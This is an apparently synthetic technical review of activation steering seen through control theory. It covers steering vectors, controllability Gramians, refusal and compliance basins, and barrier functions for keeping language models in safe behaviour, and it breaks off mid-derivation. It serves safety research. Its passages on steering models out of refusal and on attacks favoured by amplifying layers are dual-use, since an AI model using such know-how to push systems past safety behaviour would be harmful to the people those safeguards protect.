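# How much activation steering it takes to keep a language model in safe behavior

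## Steering a model as a control problem

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior without retraining it. An engineer adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activity as it runs, which can make the model refuse more often, flatter less, or answer in a different language. Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to move a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, from one condition to another with the least effort. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have treated language models as such systems. If this approach is sound, it should predict how large the added vector must be to keep a model's behavior acceptable, where inside the model to add it, and for how long. People who steer models now find these values by trial and error. Few experiments have tested such predictions directly, and most of those used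 small models.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Most work on steering relies on the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth equals the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The paper calls this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. Activations have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

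Each layer has two components. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and the other component works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one. Each run is a forward pass, so a 300-token response takes about 300 forward passes.

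Layers pass information along by adding to the residual stream, so an engineer can add a steering vector to it, and later layers will process that vector as if an earlier layer had produced it. Anything added stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by taking in part of the stream and adding back its negative, and a steering vector could be removed in the same way.

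### Building a steering vector and adding it

The standard way to build a steering vector is difference in means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that contrast in one respect, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract one average from the other. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which used a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs instead, which reduces the noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that displays the behavior and the other with the letter that displays its opposite, so the content of the question largely cancels in the subtraction. *Creating Steering Vectors via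 Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the common alternatives but builds its own vectors by difference in means.

Suppose a model's activations had three entries instead of thousands. Two prompts that lead to safe answers produce (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2), with mean (3, 2, 1). Two that lead to unsafe answers produce (1, 0, −1) and (1, 2, −1), with mean (1, 1, −1). The steering vector v is the safe mean minus the unsafe mean, (2, 1, 2), and its length is 3. A new prompt produces the activation h = (1, 3, −1). Additive steering replaces h with h + αv, where the number α is the steering strength. With α = 1, the result is (3, 4, 1).

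We measure how far steering moved the activation in the intended direction by its projection, the dot product of the activation with the unit vector (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Steering raises the projection of h from 1 to 4. The safe mean projects to 3.33 and the unsafe mean to 0.33, so α = 1 overshoots the safe mean, and α = 0.78 would match it.

How strongly a model is steered depends on the lengths of v and h as well as on α. In this example, v is almost as long as h (3 against 3.3), so α = 1 makes a very large change. In a model whose typical activation has length 100, the same vector would be only 3% as long as the activation, so α = 1 would make a small change. Some researchers also scale v to length 1, which would make the change at α = 1 in this example a third as large. Steering strengths from different models are comparable only when the length of αv is divided by the typical activation length.

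*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) proves that the shortest vector that brings an activation to a chosen projection onto the steering direction v is a multiple of v. Adding a multiple of v is therefore already optimal in this sense, but only at the layer where it is added. The text depends on what remains of that change after the later layers, and control theory can help take those layers into account.

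### State, input and linearization

A control problem starts with a state, the quantity that someone wants to move, and a control input, whatever they add to it from outside. In the formulation of Skifstad and colleagues the state is the activation z at layer k, the input u is the vector added there, and one layer of the model is one step of the system:

z(k+1) = φ_k(z(k)) + u(k)

Here φ_k stands for everything layer k does. The state contains only the newest token's activation, so its size stays fixed and the earlier tokens serve as background.

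The function φ_k is nonlinear, but most exact results about the smallest inputs needed to control a system are for linear systems. The usual remedy is to choose a reference activation, such as the mean over the safe prompts, and approximate the layer near that point by its Jacobian A, the matrix of first derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number. The layer then turns a small deviation δ from the reference into approximately Aδ, and the combined effect of several layers is approximately the product of their Jacobians.

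In the three-entry example, suppose the next layer's Jacobian keeps the first two entries of any deviation and shrinks the third to a tenth of its size. Adding the steering vector (2, 1, 2) raises the projection by 3 at first, but after the next layer the push has become (2, 1, 0.2) and the projection is only 1.8 higher. A push of the same length along the first entry alone, (3, 0, 0), passes through unchanged and raises the projection by 2, more than the steering vector does. The best push of length 3 points along (2, 1, 0.2) and raises the projection after the layer by about 2.2. Extending this calculation to many layers and thousands of entries leads to the controllability Gramian, a matrix that gives the least control energy (the sum of squared inputs) needed to reach each state.

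All of this analysis assumes that the deviation stays small enough for the Jacobian to describe the layer. This assumption may fail when the added vector is nearly as long as the activation, as with α = 1 above.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop input is fixed in advance, while a closed-loop input depends on the activation just observed. Suppose a second prompt produces (3, 1, 1), which projects to 3 and is 0.33 short of the safe mean. The fixed strength α = 0.78, which was right for the first prompt, would raise this projection to 5.33. A closed-loop rule divides each prompt's shortfall by the length of v, which gives a strength of 0.78 for the first prompt and 0.11 for the second. Skifstad and colleagues use a rule of this type, Activation-LQR, which also modifies the steering input with a matrix computed from the Jacobians.

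*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws the same contrast for models that drive robots. Constant coefficients steer the robot but often disrupt its task because they don't adjust to changes in the surroundings. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the closed-loop version as a sensor and an actuator at each layer. The sensor takes a linear reading of the activation. The actuator makes a correction only when the reading falls outside an allowed band, and the correction grows with the excess.

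Researchers do not use the labels "open loop" and "closed loop" consistently. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) show that difference-in-means steering has the form of a proportional controller, whose correction is a multiple of the current error. They then add terms for the accumulated error and its rate of change, and call the design closed loop. Skifstad and colleagues object that it is effectively open loop, and they are right under the definition above. The "error" is an average over training prompts, computed beforehand, so two users with very different prompts receive the same vector. Directional ablation, a cruder method, is closed loop under that definition because it subtracts from each activation that activation's own component along the steering direction.

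### Two clocks

Control theory describes how a system changes over time, and two different things in a transformer could be treated as time. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing them up.

Within one forward pass, layers act as time steps. Their number is fixed, and the dynamics differ at each step because every layer has its own weights. Across a response, tokens act as time steps instead. The network is the same at every step, but the state grows because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, and each sampled token becomes new input. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treat tokens as time steps and take the exact state to be the key–value cache, the stored record of past tokens that attention draws on. Because the cache grows too large to analyze, they track a single layer's activation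 for the latest token and assume that the model always picks its most likely next token. This simplification loses information because two partial responses can have similar activations at that layer but different caches, and so continue differently.

The effect of steering does not carry over in a simple way from layers to tokens. Each new token's residual stream starts from that token's own embedding, without the steering vector. Earlier steering can still affect the new token because it may have changed which tokens the model sampled, and because it changed the cached keys and values at layers above the point of addition, which the new token can read through attention. Steering can therefore persist through the last layer and have almost no effect a few tokens later. It can also change a single word at the start of an answer, say from "Sure" to "Sorry", and determine the rest of the response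 through the text alone.

"How long" steering lasts can mean how many layers receive input or how many tokens do. Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, adds input at a single layer for every token after the prompt. BRT-Align, Karnik and Bansal's method, adds nothing while a learned safety score indicates that the current state is safe. Otherwise, it searches within a fixed radius for the input that most improves the score.

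| Method | Layers that receive input | Tokens that receive input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | one | the first position only |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | one | every token after the prompt |
| Activation-LQR | all | the newest token, in every forward pass |
| BRT-Align | one | only those where the score falls to a threshold |

Researchers applied control theory to language models by treating tokens as time steps before they treated layers that way. In *Taming AI Bots* (May 2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues described language models as discrete-time stochastic dynamical systems and asked whether a user could drive one to any state by choosing prompts. They also considered a version in which each time step is a conversation turn. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues treated prompt tokens as the control input and measured how well they could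 control the output of three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. By adding ten or fewer tokens, they could make the model produce the correct next word of a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. Activation steering developed in the same year but used little of the vocabulary of control theory. Nguyen and colleagues connected the two in 2025 by treating the layer index as time, and noted that earlier control-theoretic work had mostly stayed at the level of tokens.

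Later results are mixed. *GenCtrl* (2026) returned to dialogue and estimated which outputs a user can reach from any starting point. It found that current language and image models are seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks. *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, notes that there is still no formal theory of what activation steering can reach.

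### Where, how strong, how long

To keep a model safe, someone must first define a safe region, the set of activations or outputs that count as acceptable. This region can differ from an activation basin, which is a region where later layers move activations closer together and so undo small pushes. Once the safe region is defined, the question of how much steering a model needs can be split into separate problems, and steering can succeed at one while failing at another.

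Researchers currently find the best layer to steer by searching. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. The best layers were similar in those two models, but *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which switched the language a model writes in, found that they vary with the model, its size, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *LayerNavigator* that a bad choice of layer can weaken the intended effect and damage fluency. A successful prediction would rank the layers by gain, the change in a final readout per unit of steering added at a layer, before anyone runs the sweep, and the sweep would then confirm the ranking. The prediction should also reduce the amount of steering needed, which is a harder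 test. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) tests this by using predicted gains to spread steering over several layers and checking whether it needs less energy than simpler schedules.

A theory of steering strength should predict the dose-response curve, which plots measured behavior against steering strength. The two points of practical interest are the strength at which behavior enters the safe region and the strength at which the text begins to degrade. Panickssery and colleagues found the second by experiment and kept their multipliers below it. Their figures for the larger Llama 2 also show that the response can be nonlinear. At multipliers of −1, 0 and +1, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83, so adding the vector had about twice the effect of subtracting it. For flattery the values were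 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, a small fall in both directions. Probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so the curve should bend somewhat even where activations respond linearly. A useful theory would have to predict the bend, or at least the range of strengths over which it can be ignored.

How long to steer across layers is part of the question of where to steer. Across tokens, the choice is between full steering, at every generated token, and prefix steering, over a short span that starts at the last token of the prompt. The schedule in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) is a compromise that starts strong and fades as generation proceeds. The choice depends on how fast the effect fades once steering stops. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes this in terms of persistence, the degree to which a token's alignment with the steering direction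 carries over to the next token. In a simple model where the effect of a push is multiplied by the persistence at each token, a persistence of 0.5 leaves about 3% of the effect after five tokens, and a persistence of 0.95 leaves about 36% after twenty. One could test this by estimating persistence from a few short runs, predicting how many tokens of steering a response of a given length needs, and checking whether the behavior holds to the end of the response when steering stops at that point.

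## What a behavioral basin is and how its edges are found

Researchers have defined the boundary of acceptable behavior by what later layers do to an activation, by how unusual the activation is, or by whether a person or a classifier would accept the resulting text. These definitions give overlapping regions, but an activation can be inside one and outside another.

### Three kinds of region

An activation basin is a region where later layers pull activations together, or at least spread them less than they do near its edge. It depends only on the model's computation, so finding one requires no judgment about the text.

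Researchers find a normal range statistically, by projecting many activations onto one direction and marking off the usual values. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this along a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters it can play.

Defining a safe region starts with judging which outputs are safe. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) took responses labeled safe or unsafe, recorded the activation at every response token, and trained neural networks to score safe activations at zero or above. The region is the set of activations that score at least zero. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes an earlier version with flat boundaries, in which a safe activation must satisfy a set of linear inequalities after a learned transformation. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to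 Recovery*, judge the consequences of outputs instead of their text. In one example, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living.

Suppose that along a refusal direction, later layers pull projections below 2 toward 0 and projections above 2 toward 5. The model then has a compliance basin and a refusal basin, with an edge at 2. Suppose also that ordinary answers project to between −1 and 1. If someone asks how to poison a neighbor and the model begins to explain, its activation might project to 0.5, which is well inside the compliance basin and within the normal range, even though the answer is unsafe. An activation at 1.7 is outside the normal range, but later layers pull it back toward 0, and the text may be a good answer to a harmless question.

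Measurements show similar mismatches. In *The Assistant Axis*, "angel" and "demon" personas lie about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared the default state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages with a lower limit set using English data. Only English was above the limit, so a controller that enforced it would alter the model's default behavior in the other 30 languages. The limit may still provide some information about risk, because the languages with the least training data fall furthest below it, and earlier research found that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeed more often in such languages.

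### Probing activations with a circle

Researchers first looked for the edges of basins along straight lines. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced an activation after the first layer with mixtures of the activations from two prompts, and measured how far the model's final activation moved. When the prompts were dissimilar, the final activation hardly moved near either end of the line but moved sharply somewhere in between.

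Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used circles instead. A straight line eventually reaches very long activations, and many models rescale what each layer reads, so that far out on the line a layer adds nearly the same vector everywhere. A circle centered at the origin avoids this because every point on it has the same length. For an activation x and a perpendicular unit direction u, the circle is

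γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and x̂ is the unit vector along it. At θ = 0 the point is x itself, and at 90° it is a vector of the same length along u. The researchers pass each point through a block of one or more layers, f, which gives an output curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They then compute the speed of this curve, the length of its derivative with respect to θ. Where the speed is low, the layers pack neighboring activations together compared with the rest of the circle. Where it is high, they spread them apart. A basin shows up as a dip in speed and its edge as a peak.

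Suppose an activation has length 100, and the speed is low near 0°, peaks at 35° and reaches a second low at 50°. The edge between the two basins is then at 35°. Steering moves the activation in a straight line along u, so turning it by 35° takes a push of 100 × tan 35°, or 70 units. Reaching the second low takes 119 units, which is more than the activation's length.

These two dips are less than 180° apart, which shows that the layers are nonlinear in between. A linear map turns a circle into an ellipse (in special cases a circle or a line segment), and the speed along an ellipse has only one minimum per half-turn. A Jacobian computed at x therefore contains no information about the peak. A single dip is much weaker evidence of nonlinearity, because an ellipse has one too.

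Finlayson and colleagues ran these probes on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. On circles in random directions, the speed dipped at natural activations (those from ordinary web text and documents) and peaked about 90° away on either side. They then drew circles through pairs of natural activations and passed the circles through several layers. Each activation was in its own dip, and the speed peaked between the two. They call this peak a velocity barrier.

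Comparing natural activations with synthetic ones tests whether any plausible-looking vector would behave this way. "Shuffled" activations take each entry from a different natural activation, and "Gaussian" activations are drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Synthetic pairs generally shared a single dip with no barrier. On 128 new natural pairs, barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic one, so guessing would score 0.5. The barriers must therefore depend on something about natural activations beyond their mean and covariance. After a single layer, the speed profiles of natural and synthetic activations did not differ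 significantly.

A second measure, the ratio of an activation's length after a block of layers to its length before, gave less uniform results. Natural activations usually grow a little, while many synthetic ones shrink. In Llama, a threshold on this growth separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.983 at layer 18 but only 0.555 at layer 31. As synthetic activations passed through later layers, their growth gradually approached the natural rate, which suggests that the layers move them toward regions where natural activations occur.

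In some of these experiments, the researchers removed all the preceding text except the marker that starts a sequence, to isolate the components that work on each token separately. Growth profiles looked similar with the text restored, but the edges of a basin could still shift in the middle of a long conversation. Where speed is low, the layers stretch activations less than elsewhere on the circle, but they don't necessarily undo a push.

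### The refusal and compliance basins

To study refusal, Finlayson and colleagues built a difference-in-means steering vector for Llama 3 8B Instruct from harmful and harmless requests, using activations at the token that ends the user's message. At every token of a response, they then mapped how much the layers expand the space along this refusal direction and one random direction.

For the request "Why is the sky blue?", the activations fell in one basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. The model refused the request "How do I poison someone?", and its activations fell in a deep basin on the refusal side, often with a shallow one on the compliance side. The researchers then repeated the question about the sky and steered only the first token of the response, just strongly enough to reach the low-speed point on the refusal side. The model refused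 to answer, and its later activations tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering. This is an extreme case of prefix steering, since people who steer toward refusal usually apply a weaker push at every token.

The result is suggestive, but it consists of maps for only one harmless and one harmful request in one model, with no success rate over many prompts. The experiment shows that a push can move the model into refusal, but refusing to explain the color of the sky is a mistake. A safety test would measure whether a push stops harmful answers to jailbreaks without changing ordinary answers.

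A map along one refusal direction could also miss edges in other directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) found that one direction is enough to control the refusals that come from safety training, but even five directions did not reliably capture refusal in general contexts.

### Switching from English to Chinese

In the same paper's quantitative test, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English toward Chinese. The script of a single token usually shows whether the model is writing Chinese, so no judge has to read the output. They computed a difference-in-means vector from English to Chinese, using layer-16 activations for Wikipedia text, and added it to the model's English activations. They compared four ways of setting the vector's strength, testing each on 10,000 held-out tokens from English Wikipedia, the source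 they had used for tuning, and on 10,000 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, with Wikipedia excluded.

The adaptive method follows the circle from each activation toward Chinese and chooses the strength that reaches the deepest speed minimum in that direction, up to a maximum strength. If the only other minimum is in the opposite direction, as often happens when the output is already Chinese, the method applies no steering. For the fewer than 0.5% of tokens with no other minimum in either direction, it uses the tuned fixed strength. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was in a non-Chinese script, not counting punctuation and other neutral tokens.

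| Strength | Rule | Wikipedia | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | the full difference between the two averages | 17.16% | 18.74% |
| Tuned | one fixed strength, the best on 1,000 Wikipedia activations | 11.18% | 8.18% |
| Adaptive | land each activation in the next dip | 10.55% | 6.61% |
| Oracle | the best strength for each token, found by checking the output | 4.43% | 3.92% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength on both sets by statistically significant margins. The paper's headline 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens is for FineWeb, where their share fell from 8.18% to 6.61%. On Wikipedia the reduction was about 6%. Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from tuning a single number, the strength. The adaptive method closed 37% of the remaining gap to the oracle on FineWeb and 9% on Wikipedia. For about 6% of the Wikipedia tokens, the adaptive method produced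 a non-Chinese token that another strength would have avoided, so the strength at the bottom of the next dip is often not the best choice.

The larger gain on FineWeb supports the idea of basins. A strength tuned on Wikipedia may suit other text less well, whereas the adaptive method finds the dips for each activation. This is the best evidence so far that the edges of basins help predict how strongly to steer, but it covers only one pair of languages and one next token at a time. Nobody can judge harmfulness from a token's script, and the experiment did not measure whether the model would continue in Chinese after the steering stopped.

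### Reaching a region and staying in it

Control theorists treat getting into a region and staying there as separate problems. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) associates stability with driving a system to a point or a set, and safety with never leaving a set. A region is forward invariant under a given controller if every path that starts inside stays inside. It is controlled invariant if, from every starting point in it, some permitted input can keep the system inside.

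A region can look safe and still fail this test. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) gives the example of a robot with limited brakes between two walls. If it moves at 4 meters per second and can slow by at most 2 meters per second each second, it needs 4 meters to stop. If it is 3 meters from the wall ahead, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no input can prevent a collision. The remedy is to shrink the region to the combinations of position and speed that leave enough room to brake.

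Pandya and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. Their maximal safe set contains only the situations from which the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely. A shopping assistant that has agreed to a large payment due tomorrow may be outside this set even though today's balance is still healthy. An answer that opens with "Sure, here are the steps" may likewise lead to harm, although it contains nothing harmful yet. Tran and colleagues label every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including harmless opening words, so the boundary their networks learn may not separate text that is already harmful from text that is about to become harmful. They state that their guarantees hold only if the learned boundary captures the intended safety property.

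Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a smooth system in continuous time stays inside a region if its state never moves outward at any point on the boundary. At each boundary point where the system drifts outward, Lin and colleagues divide the speed of the drift by the strongest inward push available. If the ratio is at most 1 everywhere, the region is controlled invariant, meaning that steering can keep the state inside it. Suppose a model's projection has to stay above 2 and, near that edge, falls by 0.6 per token without steering. If steering can raise it by up to 2 per token, the ratio is 0.3 and the region can be held. If the engineer caps steering at 0.5 per token to protect fluency, the ratio is 1.2, and the engineer must either allow stronger steering or accept a smaller region.

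Activations jump from one token to the next, so an activation could go from well inside the region to outside it without landing on the boundary. A controller would therefore need a margin at least as wide as the largest expected jump.

If an activation basin persists from one token to the next, a model inside it needs little steering to stay there. In the refusal example, one push moved the model into the basin, and it remained there without further input, at least for that answer. Keeping a model in a safe region outside any such basin requires input for as long as it writes. Countering a drift of 0.6 at each of 300 tokens takes a control energy of 108 (300 × 0.6²), compared with 25 for a single push of 5 units. The language test measured only whether steering reaches Chinese, not whether the model stays there.

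### Distance to the edge

A difference-in-means steering vector connects the centers of two groups of activations, but an activation's distance from the center can be a poor guide to how close it is to leaving its basin. That depends on its distance from the edge. For example, suppose a long, thin basin extends 10 units from its center along its length and 1 unit across its width. An activation 8 units from the center along the length is still 1 unit from the nearest edge, while one only 0.9 units from the center across the width will leave after a push of 0.1 units toward the nearest edge.

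In *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, Halekotte and Feudel (2020) used this idea to study 59 plant-pollinator networks and the power grid of Great Britain. For each, they searched for the smallest sudden disturbance that would permanently push the system out of its desired state. The length of this disturbance measures how robust the system is, and its direction shows where the system is weak. In one network from Jamaica, the smallest such shock caused the loss of ten species in a sparsely connected part of the network. Halekotte and Feudel warn that the size of a basin can understate the risk, because even a large basin may have an edge close to the desired state in one direction.

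The distance to the edge sets the minimum push needed to move a model into a different basin. In the circle example, crossing the edge took 70 units and reaching the bottom of the next dip took 119, which requires nearly three times the control energy. Stopping just past the edge takes less energy, but a small disturbance can then push the activation back across it. The distance also differs between activations, so no fixed strength suits them all.

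An engineer who wants to keep a model in its current basin needs to know the distance to the nearest edge in any direction. A circular probe gives only an upper limit on that distance, because it finds an edge along a chosen direction and a closer one may lie elsewhere in a space of thousands of dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that activations resist pushes less along directions that correspond to a single concept than along mixtures of two, so distances measured in random directions could make the nearest edge seem farther away than it is. Halekotte and Feudel searched for the nearest edge by starting with a large disturbance, then repeatedly turning it toward the most damaging direction and shrinking it. Their search can settle on an edge that is only locally the nearest, so they ran it many times.

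A safety classifier's score does not measure an activation's distance from the edge of the safe region. Lin and colleagues prove that one can change the scores at any finite number of points inside a safe region to any positive values without moving the boundary or losing the formal guarantee. So an activation that scores 0.9 may be closer to the edge than one that scores 0.3. They also point out that even the true distance does not account for motion. An activation 5 units from the edge that drifts outward by 2 units per token will be outside after three tokens, while one that is 1 unit away and drifting inward may never leave.

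## Controllability and minimum energy, computed for a transformer

Crossing the edge in the circle example took a push of 70 units at one layer. An engineer can also divide the input among several layers, and control theory has a standard way to calculate the least total input needed. For a transformer the result is an estimate, because the calculation approximates each layer by its Jacobian.

### From a stack of layers to one linear map

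Take the activations that a model produces for some prompt without steering, and use them as the reference at every layer. Let δ(k) be the deviation from the reference on entering layer k, and let A(k) be that layer's Jacobian at the reference. The engineer can push only along certain directions, which form the columns of an input matrix B(k), and the vector u(k) lists how far to push along each. For small deviations,

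δ(k+1) = A(k)δ(k) + B(k)u(k)

Control theorists call this a linear time-varying system because the matrices change from one step to the next. Skifstad and colleagues use the same equation, but their reference is the mean activation over a set of desirable prompts. Because layers are nonlinear, the average of many runs is not a run of the model, so their error bound includes a term for the mismatch.

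Applying the equation three times, starting from the reference, gives the deviation after three layers:

δ(3) = A(2)A(1)B(0)u(0) + A(2)B(1)u(1) + B(2)u(2)

The first push passes through two more layers, and the last passes through none. If we place the three matrices side by side to form a single matrix R and stack the three inputs into a single vector U, then δ(3) = RU. The same construction works for any number of layers.

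### Why the rank test is uninformative here

A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target, some sequence of inputs leads from one to the other. Since the final deviation is RU, this holds exactly when the columns of R span the whole activation space, so that R has rank n, the number of entries in an activation. If A and B are the same at every step and there are at least n steps, this becomes Rudolf Kalman's well-known condition that the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, trace the idea to Kalman's 1960 work.

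*Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) linearizes continuous-depth networks along a reference trajectory and applies a rank test for controllability. Its theorem is exact only for the linearized system. Passing the test supports conclusions about small deviations from the reference in the original network, but a network that fails may still be controllable in ways the linearization misses.

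In a transformer, the result of the test usually follows from how the engineer sets up the problem. Suppose the engineer may add any vector after any layer, as in Activation-LQR. Then R contains the identity matrix, so R has rank n whatever the Jacobians are. The engineer can let the model run to the last layer and add the difference between the target and the activation there. This also works in the nonlinear model, and would work with random weights.

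If the engineer may use only one steering vector per layer, R has one column per layer, so its rank is at most the number of layers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, so the inputs can reach at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions of its activations. The model therefore fails the test even if the steering vector works perfectly.

Whether a model is controllable can also depend on how the state is defined. *Controllable AI* defines the state at each layer as the activations of all tokens together. In a model that reads from left to right, changing the newest token's activation cannot change the activations of earlier tokens. A controller that edits only the newest token therefore fails the controllability test for this larger state, though it passes if the state is only the newest token's activation.

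Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, object more generally that the rank condition only tests whether a network is controllable, and controlling it may still require an unrealistically large input. For steering, it is more useful to restrict the input to the few directions an engineer would use and calculate how much input a given change in output requires.

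### The Gramian and the least energy

Many different inputs U can produce the same final deviation x. The one with the least control energy, or sum of squares, is Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹x, where ᵀ marks the transpose of a matrix. Any other solution equals this one plus a vector that R maps to zero. Such a vector is perpendicular to the first solution, so it can only add energy. The matrix RRᵀ is the finite-horizon controllability Gramian, W. For three layers,

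W = B(2)B(2)ᵀ + A(2)B(1)B(1)ᵀA(2)ᵀ + A(2)A(1)B(0)B(0)ᵀA(1)ᵀA(2)ᵀ

and the least energy that reaches x is

E_min = xᵀW⁻¹x

One can also compute W layer by layer, starting from zero and replacing W with AWAᵀ + BBᵀ at each step. In a stable system with constant matrices and no final step, W converges to the solution of W = AWAᵀ + BBᵀ. Many textbooks start from this equation, but it doesn't fit a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers with different weights. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) also starts from it, but treats a network as static and stacks all its hidden layers into one state. A is then zero and W reduces to BBᵀ, which measures how easily the network's input can influence each neuron but not how to divide steering among layers.

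The eigenvectors of W are perpendicular directions in activation space, and moving one unit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes energy 1/λ. Directions with small eigenvalues are therefore hard to reach, and no input can reach a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. A direction can be hard to reach because later layers shrink pushes along it. It can also be hard to reach because all the available pushes arrive at the last layer pointing nearly the same way, so moving in any other direction takes large pushes that mostly cancel.

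If the engineer may add any vector at every layer, W equals the identity matrix plus terms that cannot lower its eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue is at least 1. No deviation of length 1 then requires more than 1 unit of energy. A direction can require more only if the engineer restricts the input.

### An example with two entries

Suppose activations have two entries. Every layer leaves the first entry of a deviation unchanged and halves the second, so A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5. The engineer can push only along b = (1, 1), at three successive steps, starting from zero deviation. By the end, a first push of size 1 has become (1, 0.25), a second has become (1, 0.5), and a third is still (1, 1). Adding the products of these vectors with themselves gives

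W = [[3, 1.75], [1.75, 1.3125]]

The table shows the cheapest inputs for four targets.

| Target | Inputs, first to last | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.14, 0.21, 0.93 | 0.93 |
| (1, −1) | 2.14, 0.79, −1.93 | 8.93 |
| first entry 1, second entry free | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00, 0.50, −0.50 | 1.50 |

A single push of size 1 at the end would reach (1, 1) with an energy of 1, and the best combination of pushes uses slightly less. The target (1, −1) is just as far from the start but takes almost ten times the energy. Every push moves both entries the same way, so the engineer has to push up early, let the second entry fade, and push down at the end. The eigenvalues of W are 4.10 and 0.21. Moving one unit takes an energy of 0.24 in the easy direction, roughly (0.85, 0.53), and 4.68 in the hard direction, (0.53, −0.85).

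Control energy doesn't limit the size of any single push, which matters if large pushes damage the text. If the engineer caps every input at a size of 1, the system can't reach (1, −1), even though it passes the rank test. It can still reach (1, 0), because the largest input for that target is exactly 1.

Researchers often reduce W to a single number, and the choice of number can change the conclusion. Summers and colleagues list several, including the sum of the eigenvalues, the smallest eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues of W⁻¹. In this example the average eigenvalue is 2.16, which suggests that a typical unit move takes about 0.46 units of energy. The true average over all directions is half the sum of the eigenvalues of W⁻¹, or 2.46. With thousands of entries, a few very small eigenvalues of W can dominate that average, and these are usually the hardest to estimate from data.

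### Moving a state away and bringing it back

Lindmark and Altafini distinguish between the energy needed to drive a system from zero to a given state and the energy needed to return it to zero. In directions where the system's own dynamics shrink deviations, reaching a state is hard because the input has to overcome the decay, while returning to zero is easy because the decay brings the state most of the way back. In directions where the dynamics amplify deviations, reaching a state is easy and returning to zero is hard.

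In the two-entry example, creating a deviation of 1 in the second entry, with the first entry at zero, takes an energy of 3.43. If that deviation is already present at the start, three layers shrink it to 0.125 without any input, and removing the rest takes an energy of 0.05. The layers do not shrink the first entry, so creating or removing a deviation of 1 there takes an energy of 1.5.

If an attack and a defense use the same input directions, later layers favor the defense where they shrink deviations from the safe reference and the attack where they amplify them. A single number for how hard a model is to control doesn't show which side is favored.

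### What it takes to leave other behavior alone

An engineer rarely needs the whole activation to reach an exact state. Usually the target is a readout, such as the projection onto a refusal direction, and everything else may end up anywhere. For a readout along a unit vector c, the least energy that changes the projection by r is

E = r² / (cᵀWc)

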